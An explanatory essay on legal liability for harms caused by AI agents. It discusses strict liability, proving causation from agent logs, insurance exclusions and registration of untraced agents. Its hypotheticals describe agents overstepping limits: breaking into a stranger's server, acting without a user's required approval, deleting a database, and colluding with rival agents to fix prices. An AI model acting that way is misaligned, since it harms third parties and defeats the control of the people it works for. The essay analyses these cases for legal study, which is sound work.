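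The worry about careful companies seems overstated, as the vendor with 10,000 hotel customers shows. Its agents cause 20 break-ins a year, which cost strangers $3 million, and an approval step would prevent 16 of them. Under strict liability, the vendor pays $3 million a year without the step and $800,000 with it ($600,000 in damages and $200,000 for the step), so it still has a strong reason to take care. Under negligence law, four strangers would bear the remaining $600,000 in losses because the vendor has been careful, whereas strict liability makes the vendor pay, and it can spread the cost over its customers at $60 each.

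The group's concern about the extent of liability is harder to answer. A defective toaster can burn down a house, but one agent can expose the documents of everybody who uses a cloud company, and the victims' losses can lead to further losses. Companies might stay out of useful markets if they could not estimate what they might owe. The group discussed capping total liability, applying the rule only to high-risk uses or consumer products, and limiting claims by the number of steps between the agent and the harm. With a limit of one step, the cloud company in the Alice example could claim for the attack on its servers, but its customers could not claim for their stolen identities. This limit would be easy to apply, but it would exclude the people least able to afford the loss.

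Singapore's existing product liability rules are too narrow to cover losses from AI, and the group advised against new legislation there without further study. American legislators have been more willing to propose rules. S 358, a bill introduced in Rhode Island's Senate in 2025, would make developers of some AI models strictly liable to people who were not using the models. As in the employee analogy, the developer's liability would depend on whether the model's conduct would have been a tort or a crime if a human had done it.

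In Congress, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The stranger is such a third party. If the final text required neither carelessness nor foreseeability, he could claim his $150,000 from the model developer. That provision would not make the hotel or the vendor liable, so under it he could collect only what the developer could pay.

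## Proving the cause, and finding someone who can pay

Even under strict liability, the stranger would recover his $150,000 only if he could connect the damage to the company he is suing and that company had the money.

In a negligence claim, he must also show that the loss would probably not have happened if the company had taken reasonable care. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1968), a night watchman drank tea that contained arsenic, and a hospital doctor carelessly sent him home without examining him. The watchman died, but his widow lost her claim because the hospital could not have treated him in time to save him.

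In the hotel case, the carelessness might be the missing approval step, so the stranger has to show that the step would probably have kept the agent out of his server. "Probably" means a chance above 50%, and the result is usually all or nothing. If approval steps stop four such break-ins in five, he recovers the full $150,000, but if they stop two in five, he recovers nothing. In *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), a hospital missed a boy's hip injury for five days, which took away his 25% chance of avoiding a permanent disability. The House of Lords refused to award him a proportion of the loss. Some American states award a share, mostly in medical cases.

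The hotel might argue that the real cause was the agent's own decision. Mandagere (2026) reports in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the UK taskforce answers this by comparing an autonomous AI to a child, whose deliberate acts usually do not break the chain of causation. For example, in *Carmarthenshire County Council v Lewis* (1955), a four-year-old wandered out of a nursery school into the road, and a lorry driver died swerving to avoid him. The House of Lords held the council liable to the driver's widow.

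### What an agent's records show

An agent usually leaves a log, a dated list of the instructions it received, the tools it called and the answers that came back. The vendor's log might show that the agent failed to log in to a supplier's website at 2:14 a.m. and then sent commands to the stranger's server from the hotel's account. That is good evidence of whose agent it was and what it did, but not of why the model chose those commands.

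Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can look like a reliable account of why they acted. The IMDA paper warns that a model generates the text in the same way as its other output, so it may omit or misstate what led to the decision. Researchers disagree about how much weight it deserves. *Chain-of-Thought is Not Explainability*, a 2025 paper by Barez and colleagues, argues against treating the text as an explanation of the model's decision. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued the same year that the text can be highly informative even when it is not a faithful record.

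Written reasoning seems more reliable as evidence of what the model had been told than of why it acted. Alice's agent had written that it ought to consult her but that she was asleep. A court could infer that her instruction to ask first had reached the model, which rules out its having been lost by Company Y's software. The court could not be nearly as sure that the agent went ahead because the class might fill up. To establish that, an expert might have to use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations, and few claims are large enough to justify the expense.

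The stranger has none of this material. His own server may have recorded only an internet address. The hotel has its account history, the vendor has the logs and settings, and the developer has the model and its training data. He can ask a court to order disclosure, but that costs money, and the companies may try to protect their trade secrets. Only an individual suing under the EU's product liability rules gets presumptions that partly make up for the missing evidence.

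Members of the IMDA group disagreed about whether proof is harder with AI than with other technical subjects. An expert can read the parts of a system that follow fixed code. For the parts that learned from data, the claimant may have to show that the data was inadequate, but nobody can say in general how many examples a model needs, how varied they should be, or how to check that people labelled them correctly. Some members thought this made it nearly impossible to pinpoint the fault. Others replied that courts already deal with hard technical evidence and can develop the law case by case. The UK taskforce takes the second view, and Mishcon de Reya quotes its conclusion that the difficulties are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. Herbosch compares the difficulties to the problems of proof in medical malpractice, according to The Regulatory Review.

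The answer probably depends on whom the claimant sues. To show that the hotel was careless, the stranger needs the log and a list of the agent's permissions, but he doesn't need to explain how the model works internally. To show that the developer trained the model carelessly, he has to explain how the training produced a tendency to break into computers. The pessimists seem right about the claim against the developer, at least until experts can reliably trace behaviour back to training.

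### Missing records and repeated experiments

Sometimes evidence is missing because the defendant failed to record it. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a ship's employee had lost some of his hearing, and his employer had never measured the noise on board. The English Court of Appeal held that a judge should view a claimant's evidence benevolently, and the defendant's critically, when the defendant's breach of duty has made the facts hard to prove. Mandagere reports that the taskforce would extend this approach to a developer that should have recorded an AI's inputs and did not.

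In American federal courts, a jury may assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to keep them from the other side. A claimant should therefore write to the deployer and the vendor at once and ask them to preserve their logs, since vendors may routinely delete old ones. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would require consumer-facing agents to keep records of their actions.

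Experiments can fill some gaps. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects experts to run simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards. An expert for the stranger could give the same agent the same order for lamps 10,000 times without an approval step and 10,000 times with one. If the agent breaks into an outside server 50 times without the step and 10 times with it, the step prevents four in five break-ins, so it would probably have prevented this one.

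An AI agent may be easier to investigate than a human employee, because it is hard to repeat the experiment on a person, who learns from the first attempt. But the vendor may have replaced the model since the accident, and the shop's website may have changed. If the behaviour is very rare, the expert may never see it without knowing exactly what triggered it.

If proof is impossible even with the best evidence, an English court might relax the test for causation. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers had breathed in asbestos at several employers' premises and developed a fatal cancer, and scientists could not identify which exposure had caused it. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied this rule outside personal injury, so it may not help someone whose server was damaged.

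### Dividing the loss between user, hotel and vendor

A claimant who was also careless will normally receive less in damages. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that this partial defence, contributory negligence, can reduce damages but never remove them. It might apply to a user who ignored the warnings supplied with an AI system or failed to step in when errors first appeared. Private users are less likely than businesses to have their damages reduced this way, according to Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

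The taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing it is hazardous. Suppose a guest asks the hotel's agent for the quickest way to its annexe on an island, and the agent sends a route to her car across a causeway that floods at high tide. She passes a warning sign, drives on, and loses her $40,000 car. The vendor had never tested the agent's routes against tide tables, and the hotel had received two complaints about the causeway and done nothing.

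A court might find the guest 25% responsible, which reduces her damages to $30,000. If it finds the hotel half as much to blame again as the vendor, their shares are $18,000 and $12,000. In England she can collect the whole $30,000 from either company, which can then claim a contribution from the other unless their contract prevents it. Florida and several other American states generally make each defendant pay only its own share. The difference matters when one of them has no money:

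| Who bears the $40,000 | Both companies can pay | Vendor insolvent, England | Vendor insolvent, Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest | $10,000 | $10,000 | $22,000 |
| Hotel | $18,000 | $30,000 | $18,000 |
| Vendor | $12,000 | $0 | $0 |

### Losses that several agents cause together

Agents from different firms can cause a loss that none of the firms planned. Suppose three companies each send an agent to collect prices from a small shop's website. The shop's server fails at 700 requests a second, and each agent sends 400. The server crashes and the overload ruins its disks. All three companies were careless, because each could easily have limited its agent's speed. But any two of the agents would have crashed the server, so each company can truthfully argue that the crash would have happened without its agent.

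The "but for" test would let all three escape. English law avoids this with a rule called material contribution to damage, which the taskforce added to its final statement. Under this rule, a claimant may have to show only that each careless party contributed materially to the harm. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one staffed by people and the other run by AI, that carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution above a threshold. With two plants, the "but for" test fails only if each plant's waste would have been enough by itself. With three or more, it can fail even though no single contribution would have done any harm by itself, as with the shop's server. The rule is therefore likely to matter more as more agents use the same websites.

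The opposite problem arises when causation is obvious and nobody was careless. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two booksellers on Amazon offering a textbook about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by roughly 27%, until one copy cost more than $23 million. The price would have stayed normal if either program had been absent, so both caused the result. But each rule was harmless on its own. If a customer's agent had bought the book, the customer would have struggled to show that either seller was negligent, though she could have argued that the price was an obvious mistake.

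Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, suggest that a business could also be liable in American law for carelessly selecting its first agent, and for carelessly supervising it if that agent goes on to choose others badly. On this view, a claimant could sue a hotel whose purchasing agent passed a job to an unreliable agent from an unknown firm.

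Agents might also cooperate in unlawful acts. *Law at the Speed of AI* mentions price-fixing, blackmail and insider trading. Suppose the agents of three rival hotels exchange messages about a conference and settle on a minimum rate of $300 a night. Competition law forbids agreements between rivals on prices, and under the tool view the messages count as the hotels' own. Some judges may still want evidence that a person knew about the messages. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message limiting online discounts to 3%. The EU's highest court held that an agency that knew of the message and did not object could be presumed to have joined in, but that sending the message did not by itself prove that the agency knew of it.

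The UK taskforce is less confident about more autonomous AI systems than about most of its subject. According to A&O Shearman, it accepts that courts may find it difficult to hold providers of these systems liable unless tort law develops.

### Defendants without money, and what insurers did

A claimant who has proved their case may find that the defendant cannot pay. Many agents belong to private individuals such as Alice, or to small companies with few assets, and a company's shareholders do not normally have to pay its debts. Most businesses deal with this through liability insurance, which pays what the business legally owes to others. In 2025 and 2026, American insurers prepared to exclude AI from some of that cover.

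Many insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO wrote three exclusions for general liability policies, the ordinary cover for injuries and damage that a business causes. The forms are dated January 2026, and insurers can choose whether to add them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to the part of a policy that covers a firm's products and finished work. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", which clearly includes an agent built on a language model.

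The exclusions would make little difference to the stranger, because standard general liability policies already do not count electronic data as tangible property. The exclusions matter much more for physical injuries. If the hotel's agent orders a peanut dessert for a guest who has told it about her allergy, the hotel may owe her a large sum with no insurer to cover it.

It is still unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but that the Verisk executive who helped write them did not know how many insurers had adopted them. The insurer Berkley has a broader, "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. According to the broker Gallagher's guide *What construction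 companies should know*, the broadest ISO form is beginning to appear on policies. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

Cyber insurance, which covers hacks and system failures, is a better match for what agents do. But most cyber policies require a security event, such as an intrusion. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) points out that an agent can cause a loss with access that its owner deliberately gave it. The hotel's deleted booking database is that kind of loss, and some insurers may not classify it as a cyber event. Most cyber insurers have so far preferred to clarify their wording rather than exclude AI. They have few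 past claims to base prices on, and some worry that one faulty model could cause losses at many customers at once.

Other insurers have started selling the missing cover. In April 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, and the insurer Chaucer launched a liability policy for underperforming AI (Cueto, 2025, *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch AI liability insurance*). Armilla now also offers a package that combines this with cyber cover and sets out in advance which part pays for what. HSB, owned by the reinsurer Munich Re, presents its policy for smaller businesses as a response to the ISO exclusions, and the policy covers the kinds of injury and damage they exclude. HSB sells it only through other insurers and needed regulators' approval before doing so (Coverager, *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*).

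AIUC, an insurance start-up, tests AI agents by trying to make them leak data or act dangerously, and charges lower premiums for safer ones (Fortune, 2025). This could give vendors a reason to take care even where the law gives them none. But AIUC expects disputes over which policy should pay, with the deployer blaming the developer and the developer blaming the deployer's settings, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

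These policies help a victim only if the defendant bought one. Liability insurance also pays only what the insured business legally owes, so the stranger must still prove his case. If the hotel then goes bankrupt, he can claim directly from its insurer under English law.

### Agents with no known operator

Sometimes the victim cannot find out whose agent it was. Courts can order a hosting company to name the customer behind an internet address, but the name may be false or the company dissolved. In a 2026 paper, Shruti Rajagopalan sorts agents by whether one firm builds and runs them, the builder and operator are separate but known, or neither can be identified. She tests five legal doctrines against these situations, including negligence and strict liability, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. All five fail when there is no identifiable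 developer or operator, because each requires a person to hold responsible.

She proposes borrowing from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and lorries. Operators would register their agents, give them identities that others can verify, and show that they can pay for harm. Records would cover each agent's whole life, and authorities could suspend the agent. American lorry companies must already register and hold at least $750,000 of liability cover to carry ordinary freight between states.

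*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register that ties every agent to a legal person, and a way to revoke the agent's authority to act. One objection is that careless and dishonest operators will not register, since anyone can download an AI model and run an agent from a rented server. Police can stop an unregistered lorry on a public road, but there is no equivalent place to stop an agent. The paper's answer is that organisations should admit only registered agents to their systems. That could work for payments and bookings, since a bank or hotel can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but it would do much less against an agent that breaks in.

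Compulsory insurance leaves a similar gap, which motor insurance fills with a shared fund. In Britain, insurers pay for the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission suggested compensation funds for victims of new technology who have a valid claim but cannot collect on it. A fund could pay the stranger even if nobody identified the operator. Someone would have to decide which companies contribute, and insurers would first have to be willing to cover agents at a price most operators can afford. Otherwise, a duty to insure would in effect ban most operators from running agents.

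### Whether the agent itself should be the defendant

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Rajagopalan argues that legal personality would achieve nothing by itself. She points out that nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders for two thousand years, and that the law can find, question, prosecute and replace those officeholders. Her examples include companies, Hindu idols, waqfs (Islamic endowments) and rivers. New Zealand's Whanganui River, a legal person since 2017, has two human guardians. An AI agent might have nobody in that role. In that case, a claimant could sue the agent, but no one would answer the claim, there would be no assets to seize, and the court could not stop the agent.

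The best argument for making an AI agent a legal person comes from shipping. Under maritime law, a claimant can sue the ship itself, and a court can seize it and sell it to pay the claim. In *The China* (1868), a steamship sank another vessel while being steered by a pilot whom the law required its owner to use. The US Supreme Court held the ship liable although its owner had done nothing wrong. The claimant did not need to find a responsible person, because the court could seize the ship. Similarly, if an agent were a legal person, it could own the digital wallet it spends from, and a victim could claim the contents without working out which company was at fault or whether the operator still existed.

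The weakness of the comparison is that a ship that can do great damage is usually worth a great deal, while an agent with ten dollars in its wallet can do $150,000 of damage. Operators could also use agents as shell companies, keeping the profits and leaving the agent with the debts. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring a minimum balance or an insurance policy for each agent. A person or company would then have to pay the premium and deal with the regulator, and Rajagopalan already wants that person or company on the register.
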